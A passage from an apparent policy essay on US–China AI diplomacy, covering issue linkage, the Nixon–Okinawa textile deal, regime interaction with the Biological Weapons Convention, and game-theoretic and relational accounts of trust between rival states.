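Until about 2012, the evidence for linkage came mainly from case studies and indirect statistical tests. Poast identified several reasons. It is often unclear whether two issues in a treaty could have been settled separately. Researchers also collected treaties but not failed negotiations, so they could not tell how often linkage offers failed, and therefore whether they helped. Finally, researchers usually split talks among several countries into pairs, which can hide the role of a third country. Belgium and Turkey, for example, are allies mainly because the United States is in NATO with them.

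To find negotiations that failed, Poast read diplomatic histories of Europe. He combined these with an existing database of alliance treaties and identified 308 alliance negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power. Of these, 181 led to an alliance and 127 did not. Only 20 of the 308 included an economic offer, 12 on trade and 8 on aid. In 1877, for example, the British prime minister, Lord Beaconsfield, wanted Austria-Hungary as an ally against Russia and asked, "How much money do you want?", but he did not get the alliance.

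Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, used matching to compare negotiations that included an offer of trade cooperation with similar ones that did not, accounting for factors such as military strength and shared borders. Between 1860 and 1945, a trade offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. However, historians may have missed some offers in talks that failed, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. When Poast allowed for such gaps, the largest effect consistent with the data and a few mild assumptions was 23 points.

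For 1815 to 1859 he found the opposite, that a trade offer lowered the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points, although he warned that the sample was very small. He had expected trade offers to do little good in those years, because European governments came to value free trade only after Britain and France signed a major trade treaty in 1860. Even if the estimate is unreliable, it seems right that an offer helps only if the other side wants what is offered.

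The later result also rests on few trade offers. The dataset has only 12, and some of them came before 1860. Matching cannot correct for what historians did not record, such as how much two governments already wanted an alliance. George Downs and colleagues argued in the 1990s that states add issues to a treaty when agreement on the main issue is already likely. If so, part of the 36 points reflects how much the governments already wanted an alliance rather than the effect of linkage.

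Trade clauses may also help alliances last. In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013), Poast studied buffer states, which lie between two rivals. They face an unusual risk of invasion, and their allies have good reason to abandon them. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than other buffer states, and their allies violated the terms less often. However, allies may have offered trade to the buffer states they already cared about most.

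Poast reasons that if linkage works for alliances, where a state's survival may be at stake, it should work almost anywhere. This is too optimistic for the AI dialogue. Although high stakes make linkage harder for allies, they usually have a common enemy, which makes it easier. The United States and China each worry that AI will strengthen the other.

The results outside alliances are mixed. Musgrave reports that Michael Tomz found little evidence that creditor countries get governments to repay their debts by threatening their trade. On farm trade, *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) argues that broad packages help governments overcome domestic opposition to opening their markets, and that institutions make such packages more credible. Davis's statistics support this, but Poast points out that she inferred linkage from the setting of the talks instead of recording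 actual offers. If Davis is right about institutions, Washington and Beijing are at a disadvantage because their AI talks take place outside any institution.

### Okinawa, Taiwan and the textile dispute

Cheap textiles from Asia were a political problem for President Richard Nixon when he took office in 1969. Southern textile interests had helped elect him and wanted protection, and Congress was threatening to restrict a much wider range of imports. Nixon did not think protection made economic sense, but he wanted Japan to limit its textile exports "voluntarily" so that he could reward his Southern supporters and keep Congress from passing the wider restrictions.

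Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, wanted the United States to return Okinawa, which it had occupied since the Second World War. Musgrave shows that by about May 1969, Nixon had decided to link Okinawa's return to Japanese textile exports. His adviser Henry Kissinger and Sato's envoy Kei Wakaizumi negotiated the terms in secret. At a summit that November, Sato agreed to restrain textile exports, and Nixon agreed to return the island on terms that included a secret provision for American nuclear weapons.

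Sato then failed to deliver, because textile exporters were an important part of his coalition. The White House reminded him that angry southern senators could block the Okinawa treaty. In August 1971 Nixon imposed a surtax on imports, and in September he gave Japan until 15 October to settle, refusing to say what would happen otherwise. Japan signed on the last day, and the Senate approved the return of Okinawa on 10 November.

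Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong were also selling more textiles to the United States, and the same industry was complaining. Washington had similar military leverage, at least over Taiwan, which depended on American protection. In April 1971 Treasury Secretary John Connally suggested threatening to withdraw American forces. Nixon told him to forget the idea because it would interfere with "another, much bigger game that we're playing". Nixon meant his secret approach to Beijing, which Connally did not know about and in which Taiwan was the most delicate subject. Nixon also rejected an adviser's idea of offering Taiwan submarines as an inducement.

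The comparison is useful because the two cases were so similar and because Nixon's tapes record why he chose differently. Musgrave concludes that presidents link issues when it serves their own aims, and that their power to block a linkage may matter more than their power to force one. Linkage also requires something to trade, which American officials lacked with Canada. They disliked Canada's growing car exports, but they could not threaten to stop defending the country without leaving the United States exposed.

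It is less clear that Okinawa settled the textile dispute. Okinawa helped Nixon get a promise in 1969, but he got a signed agreement only after two years and a direct threat to Japanese trade. Wakaizumi later called the whole affair an "act of historic folly". Musgrave's model also assumes that the parties know what the others want. He thinks this is reasonable among allies, but it is much less reasonable for the United States and China.

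The Taiwan case may be the closer parallel for AI. A president who wants a tariff truce or a successful summit has a reason to keep a dispute over AI testing separate, even if aides see a chance to gain leverage.

### Extortion, complexity and hostages

Linkage gives governments a reason to withhold what they would otherwise give freely. If Beijing learned that Washington would offer concessions in return for reports of AI incidents, it might stop sending reports that it would have sent for its own safety. Washington could do the same. Each would also exaggerate how much its own concessions hurt it. This objection to linkage is strongest where both sides benefit from the same step, as with a channel for reporting incidents, and weakest where one side loses. Beijing would lose from inspections of Chinese laboratories, and it is hard to see why it would accept them without getting something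 in return.

Offering a trade can also make a government look weak. The political scientist James Morrow argued in 1992 that an adversary may read a linkage offer as a sign that the government badly needs a deal. Poast thinks such difficulties help explain why only 20 of the 308 negotiations he studied included a linkage offer.

Spagnolo's model leaves out the difficulties that complexity creates. In the model, one grand agreement is generally better than several separate ones, but he notes that governments use separate agreements even for protecting whales and controlling ozone-destroying gases. The practical difficulties Sebenius lists, including the information negotiators need and the organisations they have to consult, probably explain much of this. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) models countries linked by trade and pollution, and finds that requiring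 them to settle several issues together has mixed effects on cooperation. A deal covering AI, chips and warheads would need approval from officials who rarely work together, and could proceed only as fast as the slowest of them.

The most serious objection to linkage is that a failure in one agreement can end another that is working. In *Linkage Politics*, Lohmann (1997) showed how cheating in one relationship can bring down cooperation in another, and identified conditions under which governments do better to separate domestic from international issues. Linked agreements can also collapse without any cheating. Suppose that each year one side has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the other has broken the AI agreement, and an independent 5% chance of making the same mistake about the nuclear one. Each agreement has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years if a false alarm ends only the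 agreement it concerns, but about a 36% chance if a false alarm about either ends both.

AI makes such mistakes more likely, since an accident can look like an attack. Milder punishments would limit the damage, and Spagnolo notes that little in his model would change if punishments were temporary. It also matters which form of cooperation is suspended. Shutting a nuclear hotline in response to an AI violation would be reckless, since both sides would lose it just when they had begun to distrust each other. Delaying a tariff cut would cost money but would not make war more likely.

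### AI safety has not yet been part of a public bargain

The United States and China trade concessions across issues. In November 2025, for example, Washington suspended for one year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths. But there is no public evidence that either government has made a concession on chips, trade or arms control in return for a step on AI safety, or the reverse.

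AI came up alongside trade and military matters in the 2026 talks, but this counts as linkage only if one government would have refused one item without the other. Neither government is known to have made tariffs or arms talks depend on the incident channel. Some proposals for the AI talks would keep export controls off the agenda, which would rule out the most obvious bargain.

That trade would be hard to make in any case. If Washington thinks that selling advanced chips harms it more than Chinese safety measures would help it, no package of the two will satisfy it. The trade would also be hard to enforce, because the United States could not take back the chips it had sold if China dropped a testing requirement the following month. Rented computing power would make enforcement easier, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. So far, though, Washington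 has been tightening its controls on such rentals.

A secret bargain is possible. Nixon and Kissinger hid the textile deal so well that the American ambassador in Tokyo insisted there was none. If Trump and Xi had made a similar arrangement on AI, outsiders might see only two seemingly unrelated moves, such as looser chip controls and, a few weeks later, a new Chinese rule on model testing. Nothing the two governments have published up to early December 2026 fits that pattern.

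## Regime interaction: how new AI institutions affect existing ones

An agreement on AI can affect another treaty even if no bargain links the two. Suppose the United States and China agreed to keep the most capable AI biology models from everyone else. The Biological Weapons Convention gives member states a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of knowledge for peaceful purposes. Many of them would see the deal as a breach of that right and say so at the convention's meetings, even if neither government had considered the convention when making the deal.

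Regime interaction is the effect of one regime on the content or performance of another. It differs from spillover, which leads governments to make new agreements, and from issue linkage, in which governments tie issues together on purpose. One set of rules can affect another without governments intending it.

### Regime complexes

Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term regime complex in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) for a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one issue area, with no agreed hierarchy among them. Their case was seeds and other plant material. The Convention on Biological Diversity recognizes each country's rights over the plants on its territory, World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require members to protect the rights of plant breeders, and a UN food and agriculture treaty provides for countries to share crop seeds. A company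 that breeds a new wheat from foreign seed may have to deal with all three, and no body has the authority to decide which takes precedence. Governments that negotiate in such a setting always have existing rules to take into account.

AI has many forums but few binding international rules. The European Union has the AI Act, and the Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but the United States and China have no such rules between them. AI institutions have therefore had few ways to affect other regimes. The best evidence on how such effects work comes from environmental treaties, which have both hindered and helped one another since the 1970s.

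### Four routes from one regime to another

The political scientists Sebastian Oberthür and Thomas Gehring break these effects into single steps, each with a source regime, a target regime and one route between them. In *Interplay* (2008), they describe four routes.

The first is knowledge. When negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change were deciding how to deal with countries that broke the rules, they had the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as a model. The two treaties did not need to share members or subject matter for negotiators to learn from one in writing the other. Nobody can force a regime's members to learn from another regime, so they tend to copy only what they find useful, and the effect is usually helpful.

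A commitment in one regime changes a government's interests when it negotiates in another. WTO members, for example, have promised not to discriminate against imports, which makes it harder for them to write trade sanctions into environmental treaties. For this to happen, the two regimes must overlap in both members and subject matter.

A regime can also affect another by changing how people behave. The Kyoto Protocol rewarded planting trees to absorb carbon. Landowners could respond with plantations of a single fast-growing species, at the expense of the varied forests that the biodiversity convention is meant to protect. This would make the convention less effective without any decision by its members.

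The last way one institution can affect another is through a link between the problems they govern. Cod eat herring, so a treaty that restores cod will leave fewer herring for another treaty to protect, even if herring fishermen don't change what they do.

Earlier research divided these effects into unavoidable connections and deliberate political designs, a distinction adapted from neofunctionalism. Gehring and Oberthür point out that the friction between the WTO and environmental treaties fits neither category, because it resulted from governments' choices but no government designed it.

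### The evidence from 163 cases

*Institutional Interaction in Global Environmental Governance* (Oberthür and Gehring, 2006) reports the largest set of cases. A team from four European institutes started with six international regimes, including those on climate and trade, and five EU environmental directives. The team chose these eleven institutions because they covered different environmental problems, mattered politically and seemed likely to interact with others. Each case-study author then looked for all the significant interactions, whether or not they had caused a political dispute, and coded them. This produced 163 cases.

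A clear majority of the cases of interaction were helpful, and about a quarter were disruptive. About half of the cases worked through behaviour and 40% through commitments. Only a small share worked through knowledge, although learning is hard to detect and the study may have missed some of it. The study left out effects that run directly between the governed problems because the causal chains were too long to trace.

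More than 80% of the interactions between two environmental institutions were helpful, but most of those between an environmental institution and one from another policy field were disruptive.

These figures are useful mainly for correcting the earlier literature, which had concentrated on conflicts. Oberthür and Gehring warn that the sample is not statistically representative, and they do not claim that the results hold outside environmental policy. They expect deliberate disruption, which was rare in their sample, to be more common in competitive fields such as security. The count also gives every case the same weight, whether it is a borrowed compliance procedure or a trade rule that discourages sanctions in a dozen treaties.

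AI diplomacy crosses policy fields whenever it touches nuclear weapons, disease or the climate. Oberthür and Gehring attribute the disruption between institutions in different fields to differences in aims and supporters, so an AI agreement's purpose is probably a better guide to its side effects than its subject is. An agreement to test whether models can help terrorists make a pathogen would have much the same aim as the Biological Weapons Convention, so it should resemble the cases in which one institution helps another. An agreement meant to protect a commercial lead would not share that aim.

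Governments also respond differently to disruptive and helpful effects. They took some collective action in a majority of the disruptive cases, but did nothing further in roughly 80% of the helpful ones. Someone will probably complain if AI rules damage another treaty, but a benefit may well go unnoticed, along with any chance to increase it.

### Why states merge regimes

*A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation* (Johnson and Urpelainen, 2012) argues that when two regimes affect each other, only harmful side effects give governments a reason to combine them. States merge regimes to limit the damage that cooperation on one issue does to another, and they have less reason to merge when cooperation on one issue helps with the other. The usual view is that helpful side effects also give states a reason to merge. The paper calls both kinds of side effect "spillovers", but the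 term does not refer here to the neofunctionalist process.

Suppose the members of a regime on issue X can choose between two measures, and the cheaper one makes issue Y worse.

| Measure | Value for X | Side effect on Y | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Careful | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A separate regime for X would choose the cheap measure, because its members consider only the value for X. A merged regime would choose the careful one and achieve a total value 3 higher. If the cheap measure helped Y by 4 instead of harming it, the total would be 9, and both a separate and a merged regime would choose that measure. Merging would then take years of negotiation and gain nothing.

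If the careful measure instead helped Y by 8, its total would be 12, but a separate regime would still choose the cheap measure and forgo a gain of 3. Economists would say that separate regimes do too little of what helps others and too much of what harms them. The arithmetic alone therefore doesn't establish the result.

The missing part is probably how states act when they disagree about which issue matters, which is where Johnson and Urpelainen start. If cooperation on X helps Y, states that care mostly about Y want the X regime to succeed. They can join and contribute, and its supporters will welcome them. If cooperation on X harms Y, the same states would prefer the X regime to fail, so its supporters have to win them over by offering something on Y, which requires a forum that covers both issues. The argument is weaker where the states that care about Y cannot join the X regime, as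 with a bilateral AI agreement.

The ozone and climate treaties fit the theory fairly well. The Montreal Protocol phased out chlorofluorocarbons, which are also powerful greenhouse gases, but this large benefit for the climate did not lead governments to merge the two regimes. The phase-out also increased the use of substitutes that warm the climate, as Gehring and Oberthür note. In 2016, governments agreed in Kigali to cut one group of these substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, under the ozone treaty, even though hydrofluorocarbons do not damage the ozone layer. Governments dealt with the harm by widening one regime rather than merging the two.

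Separate institutions therefore don't show that AI diplomacy has no effect on other risks. If an AI incident channel made nuclear accidents less likely, there would be little reason to fold it into an arms control treaty. Pressure to combine AI rules with other rules should arise where they conflict.

### Forum shopping and the case for a central AI body

When several institutions deal with the same issue, a government can take its proposal to whichever one suits it best. Political scientists call this forum shopping. Countries that want to protect whales, for instance, usually work through the International Whaling Commission, but they can also use the convention on trade in endangered species. A government can also promote a rule in one forum to contradict a rule it dislikes in another, which Raustiala and Victor call strategic inconsistency.

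The United States and China each favour forums in which they expect to have more influence. The United States prefers to deal with China directly and rejects global governance of AI. China has supported a larger role for the United Nations, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai.

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed the case for a central AI body in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). Such a body would make forum shopping harder, deal with conflicts between rules in one place, and spare small countries the cost of following a dozen sets of talks. But it might be slow and hard to reform, and it might have to settle for weak rules to attract enough members. They concluded that much depends on the design, since a badly designed central body could be worse than none. Huw Roberts and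 colleagues, in *Global AI governance* (2024), preferred to strengthen existing institutions and coordinate them better, partly because rivalry between the great powers makes a strong new body unlikely.

The environmental record gives the second view some support. The 163 cases suggest that separate treaties do not mostly obstruct one another, although diplomats spent years debating a World Environment Organization on the assumption that they do. Even the conflict between trade and the environment turned out to be manageable. By 2008, more than twenty environmental agreements contained trade measures, and according to Gehring and Oberthür, nobody had brought a dispute over any of them to the WTO. Negotiators had learned to write the measures to fit WTO rules, and the WTO had become more willing to accept them.

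That adjustment took decades, though, and there may be less time for AI. It also depended on the WTO having clear rules and a working court, so environmental negotiators knew what their agreements had to fit. AI negotiators have no comparable system to work around. For now, the choice is fairly theoretical, since a central body with real authority would need Washington's support.

### AI and the Biological Weapons Convention

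The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It had 189 members by mid-2025, according to CBW Events. The treaty has no inspectors, so its members spent years negotiating a protocol to check compliance, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

It was therefore a surprise when President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He gave no details, and the White House did not publish a plan. In October, a statement by the United States (2025) to the General Assembly's disarmament committee described a broader and vaguer "suite" of modern tools for enforcement, verification and implementation.

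The convention's members met in Geneva in December 2025. The United States did not submit a proposal to the working group on strengthening the treaty, although the group had been discussing compliance and verification and was the obvious place for one. Instead, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno spoke at a lunchtime side event on 15 December. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* describes the event. DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations under the treaty, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification only in his last paragraph, which did not mention AI. Officials at the event also avoided a question about how to maintain people's confidence in verification by AI.

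The working group has moved slowly for reasons that have little to do with AI, including its rule of deciding by consensus. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that delegates had agreed on about half of the draft final report when the December session ended, and that Iran kept reopening points on which no other delegation agreed with it. In February 2026 the Russian delegation called the discussion a "first reading" of the text, a description the chair firmly rejected, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026). In August, delegates agreed on how often a proposed group reviewing science and technology would report, according to Guthrie. They remained divided over controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to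 Keep Up* (2026).

The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned delegates that AI and other advances were making biology's destructive power more accessible, and urged them to agree on a report that week. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* lists the main recommendations under discussion as a mechanism to assess new science, measures on cooperation and assistance, and a path towards stronger compliance and verification, but not an AI verification system. More than a year after the American speech, there is little public sign that members have taken up its idea. They are discussing verification, but they were already doing so before the speech.

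#### What an AI system could and could not check

A plausible version of the system would compare governments' declarations with scientific publications, equipment purchases, satellite images and disease reports, and flag any inconsistencies. This could help the treaty's small support staff, who cannot read all of that material. But false alarms would be a serious problem, because most of the equipment for making a biological weapon also has peaceful uses and illegal programmes are rare.

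AI could make inspections much more efficient, but it cannot replace them. Suppose 10,000 laboratories have suitable equipment and 5 of them work on weapons. A system that flags 80% of the guilty laboratories and only 1% of the innocent ones would produce 4 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Telling them apart would probably require visits, and the convention has no inspectors.

The system would also need data that every government trusted. Soon after the speech, CBW Events noted that a shared system would raise questions about its training data. A model trained on secret intelligence would be hard to share, and one trained on details of past weapons programmes might be dangerous to share. If the United States built the system alone, Russia and China could dismiss any finding against them as an American accusation.

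#### Which route, and in which direction

The American proposal would work through knowledge, with the convention's members free to adopt methods developed for AI or not. Strictly speaking, this is not yet regime interaction, because the idea came from one government rather than an AI institution. It would become regime interaction if, for example, the national institutes that test AI models developed a way to measure whether a model can help with a pathogen, and the convention's new science group used their results.

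AI diplomacy could reach the convention by the other routes too:

| Route | How it could help | How it could hurt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Members borrow tests and monitoring methods from AI institutes | Members put their faith in a tool that cannot verify much |
| Commitments | A US–China promise on biological misuse makes both readier to accept similar language in Geneva | A promise to restrict biology models clashes with the right to peaceful exchange |
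| Behaviour | AI companies block dangerous requests, so fewer people can make a weapon | Governments move their experts and money from Geneva to AI talks |
| Governed problem | Safer AI speeds up vaccines, so an attack would achieve less | Safer AI spreads more widely, and biological skill spreads with it |

The behavioural route is probably the most promising for the next few years, because it does not need 189 governments to agree. A company that trains a model to refuse help with pathogens immediately makes the ban on biological weapons more effective, even if Russia or Iran objects in Geneva. This protects mainly against individuals and small groups, since a state with its own weapons scientists and models would hardly be affected.

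Experts disagree about how much governments can add. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the convention's members to spend less time on the details of Trump's proposal and use the political opening it gave them. This is sensible advice because an American president had spoken in favour of verification after the United States had resisted it for more than two decades, and other delegations can hold Washington to his words. But the opening closes if the United States does not follow up, and the side event was a poor start. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, is more sceptical and considers calls for an international agreement on the use of AI to make biological weapons "disconnected from reality".

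A bilateral understanding would at least avoid the consensus rule. On the day the September 2026 summit opened, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* urged the two presidents to start work on AI and biological weapons. Neither of the AI items that the White House listed afterwards specifically mentioned biology. The AI dialogue could still cover it, since Bessent has said that one of its aims is to keep powerful models from non-state actors.

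If it does, the way the two governments write the agreement will affect the talks in Geneva. If they create a shared standard for testing models that any country can use, the convention's members could borrow it. A private arrangement to decide who may have advanced biology models would worsen the dispute over transfers, where the working group is already stuck. On Johnson and Urpelainen's theory, that kind of conflict would also create pressure to combine the two sets of rules. They would probably be combined under the convention, where Russia and Iran could block the result.

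## Trust between rivals: a belief about incentives or a relationship

If a government keeps an AI agreement only because it would lose too much by cheating, its rival has little reason to worry less about cheating on other issues, where the losses may be smaller. If American officials instead came to trust China to deal honestly over AI, they might take more risks with it on nuclear weapons or disease, without a new bargain or new rules. People who call the AI talks a first step towards wider cooperation often seem to have something like this in mind.

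Whether trust built through AI diplomacy can realistically carry over to other global risks depends on what trust is. Some scholars treat trust as an estimate of what another state wants, which should change with the evidence. Others treat it as a relationship between people, which can change how they interpret the evidence.

### Trust as a probability

In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political theorist Russell Hardin described trust as "encapsulated interest". One person trusts another if she thinks he has his own reasons to look after her interests, usually because he wants their relationship to continue. For Hardin, people always trust someone to do a particular thing, so a patient may trust a surgeon to operate on her but not to manage her savings. Such specific trust has no tendency to spread from AI to nuclear weapons unless similar interests apply in both.

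Kydd applied a related idea to rival states in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it in a book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In this theory, a trustworthy state would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it. Trust is the probability one state assigns to the other being trustworthy.

Suppose a trustworthy state values the possible outcomes as follows.

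| | The other cooperates | The other does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| It does not | 3 | 2 |

An untrustworthy state gets 4 from exploiting its partner and 3 from mutual cooperation, with the other values unchanged, so it does better by not cooperating, whatever the other side does.

Let *p* be the probability that the other state is trustworthy, and assume for now that a trustworthy partner will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 4*p* on average, and refusing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Cooperating is at least as good as refusing if 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, that is, if *p* is at least 2/3.

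The partner makes the same calculation, so both states need enough trust to cooperate. Two trustworthy states that each put *p* at 0.6 will refuse, even though both would prefer cooperation. This is a form of the security dilemma, in which states that want only to be safe end up in conflict because neither can be sure of the other's intentions.

The threshold also depends on how bad it is to be exploited. If that outcome were worth −4 instead of 0, *p* would have to be at least 6/7. If it were worth 1.5, only slightly worse than no cooperation, a *p* of 1/3 would be enough.

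### Costly signals

Words alone do little to raise *p*, because an untrustworthy state can say the same things. A costly signal is an act that an untrustworthy state would be less willing to perform than a trustworthy one. Suppose half of all states are trustworthy, so *p* starts at 0.5. If 90% of trustworthy states and 30% of untrustworthy ones would make a certain gesture, then out of 100 states, 45 trustworthy and 15 untrustworthy ones would make it. Seeing a state make the gesture therefore raises *p* to 45/60, or 0.75, which is above the threshold of 2/3.

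If 80% of untrustworthy states would make the gesture too, the figures are 45 and 40, and *p* rises only to 0.53. The gesture may have required a large sacrifice, but it is weak evidence of motives if nearly every state would have made it.

Kydd expects useful signals to exist because trustworthy and untrustworthy states lose equally if the other side exploits their gesture, but only untrustworthy states also give up a chance to exploit the other side. Trustworthy states should therefore be willing to take somewhat larger risks. If the stakes are too small, untrustworthy states will copy the gesture so they can cheat later, when more is at stake, and if the stakes are too large, even trustworthy states will be afraid to make it. Kydd argued in 2005 that there is always a suitable range in between, however little the two sides trust each other at the start.

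Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested this in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. Each player was secretly either benign or hostile, and earned money according to payoffs like those above. Players knew the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. They played one round, guessed their partner's type, and then played a second round. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth to twice those in the second.

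A cooperative move was better evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were lowest, but nearly 85% when they were highest. As Kydd's model predicts, two benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round after middling stakes, but even then they did so only a little over 40% of the time. When they started with low trust, they failed to cooperate in 60% to 80% of cases, at stakes where the model implies that they should have been able to reassure each other.

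Some players were too pessimistic. Benign players who refused to cooperate when it would have benefited them guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who took the risk. These players were students playing for a dollar, while presidents may reason more carefully but also have much more to lose. Still, the result is discouraging for the United States and China, which start with little trust.

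Most AI diplomacy so far is weak evidence of good faith. A government that planned to cheat would have little reason to refuse a dialogue or an unstaffed incident channel, or to object to a statement that humans should control nuclear weapons. Reporting a serious AI accident that the other government had not noticed would be stronger evidence, since a state with something to hide would probably keep quiet. Even this would not be conclusive, because a cheating government might report small accidents so that others would believe it about large ones.

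A concession may not reassure a rival even when it involves a real sacrifice. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation, argues that policymakers judging an adversary's reassurances look for signs that its leaders have risked their own political positions. If so, an AI concession that an American president had to defend against angry senators would reassure Beijing more than one that nobody at home had noticed. American officials would find such risks harder to detect in China, where leaders settle most of their disputes in private.

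### How far a signal on one issue reaches

A gesture on AI can change beliefs about another issue only if motives on the two are connected. Suppose a Chinese gesture has raised American trust on AI from 0.5 to 0.75. Let *q* be the chance that China's motives on a second issue match its motives on AI. If they don't match, the gesture is uninformative and trust on the second issue stays at 0.5. Trust there becomes

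0.75*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 + 0.25*q*.

Trust on the second issue reaches the threshold of 2/3 only if *q* is at least 2/3. At a *q* of 0.4, it rises to 0.6, so some trust carries over but nobody acts differently. If the second issue is more dangerous, so that the threshold is 6/7, the gesture is not enough even when motives match perfectly.

Failing to make the gesture can lower trust on a second issue by more than making it would raise it. With the same numbers, 5 trustworthy and 35 untrustworthy states out of 100 would fail to make the gesture, so trust in a state that failed to make it would drop to 5/40, or 0.125. With a *q* of 2/3, trust on the second issue would then fall from 0.5 to 0.25, whereas the gesture would have raised it to only 0.67. The drop is larger because most states would have made the gesture. An alert channel that one side ignored in a real emergency could therefore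 harm other talks more than a working channel would help them.

Nobody has measured *q* for AI and other risks, but it should be higher where the same motive explains a government's behaviour on both. Reporting an AI accident or a disease outbreak requires a government to admit a failure before it knows how bad the failure is. A government that promptly reported an AI accident might well do the same for an outbreak, although the health officials who discover an outbreak may be more afraid of their superiors than engineers at an AI company are of theirs.

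The link to nuclear weapons looks weaker. Washington and Beijing both want to keep powerful models away from terrorists, but either could sincerely want this while also seeking a military advantage over the other. Their cooperation against terrorists is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle their own military rivalry. An AI limit that reduced a country's military power would be better evidence, but neither country has offered one.

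When the same person decides both issues, *q* may be higher. Xi has the final word on AI and on nuclear forces, so a sacrifice he makes on one might reveal something about how he weighs safety against advantage. An AI decision he left to a ministry would reveal less.

### Trust as a relationship

Someone has to estimate the 90% and the 30% in the formula for costly signals. A leader who is certain that the enemy is deceitful will assume that it makes every friendly gesture for hostile reasons, and will use 90% for both. Then no gesture can change that leader's mind, however much the sender gives up to make it. Probably the best argument for the relational account is that something has to change how leaders interpret signals before the signals can work.

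Aaron Hoffman, in *Building Trust* (2006), defined trust as a willingness to place the fate of one's interests under another's control in a particular context. The trusting side believes, without being certain, that the other will protect those interests even if doing so somewhat harms its own. In Hardin's account, people honor trust because it serves their own interests. Hoffman's definition allows for people who honor trust even when it doesn't serve their interests, and a government that expected another to act this way would have more reason to trust it on a new subject with different incentives.

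Leaders first need what Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler, in *The Security Dilemma* (2008), called security dilemma sensibility. This is the ability to see that the other side may be acting out of fear, and that one's own actions may have caused that fear. An American official with this sensibility would consider whether chip controls make China less willing to report its AI accidents.

Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies* (2018) argued that leaders who meet in person may form a bond if each sees the other as a human being with compatible interests and picks up signs of sincerity that are hard to fake. When the bond is strongest, they stop calculating whether the other will betray them. Wheeler calls this bonding trust, and thinks that it comes before enemies can read each other's signals accurately.

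Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable XI-4*, debated Wheeler's book. Janice Gross Stein pointed out that its conditions are so demanding that only one of his three cases, Reagan and Gorbachev, met them and led to an agreement. In another case, the prime ministers of India and Pakistan came to trust each other in 1998 and 1999, but Pakistan's army chief, General Musharraf, wrecked their peace process by attacking at Kargil. Keren Yarhi-Milo added that the theory can't predict which leaders will bond or explain how their trust spreads to anyone else.

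Stein also described an agreement reached without a bond between the leaders. Egypt's President Anwar Sadat went to Jerusalem in 1977 and spoke to the Israeli parliament. He and Prime Minister Menachem Begin disliked each other intensely, but according to Stein most of Israel's senior leaders understood that he wanted peace. Two years of hard bargaining produced a treaty that has lasted since. Wheeler replied that Begin himself did not see the visit as evidence of peaceful intent, and that the two sides needed American mediation. Even so, a durable agreement evidently did not require a bond.

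After Donald Trump met Kim Jong-un in Singapore in 2018, he spoke of a "very special bond" and said that he trusted Kim. Their next summit, in Hanoi, failed, and North Korea kept its nuclear weapons. Wheeler thought that one or both leaders might have been faking the bond to get a better deal. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a bond is real, so warm words between Trump and Xi are weak evidence that either trusts the other.

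Generalized trust is a disposition that someone brings to politics in general, unlike Wheeler's kind of trust, which exists between two people. Rathbun (2011), in *Before Hegemony*, argues that this disposition comes before international institutions and helps create them, contrary to the usual view that states build institutions because they do not trust each other. Rathbun's *Trust in International Cooperation* supports the argument by showing that people in the same position differ widely in their willingness to cooperate. For example, American Democrats supported stronger multilateral commitments than Republicans when the United States was considering the League of Nations, the UN and NATO.

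Generalized trust is only a default, so someone who has it can still distrust a state that has broken its word. This limits how much it can help the AI dialogue, because most American officials already have strong views about China and do not judge it as they would a stranger.

### Reagan and Gorbachev

When Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, neither superpower believed the other would keep an arms agreement. In December 1987 he and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each side send inspectors into the other's territory. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, presents the end of the Cold War as a story of growing trust. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, argues that the missiles would never have been withdrawn if the two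 leaders had not come to trust each other.

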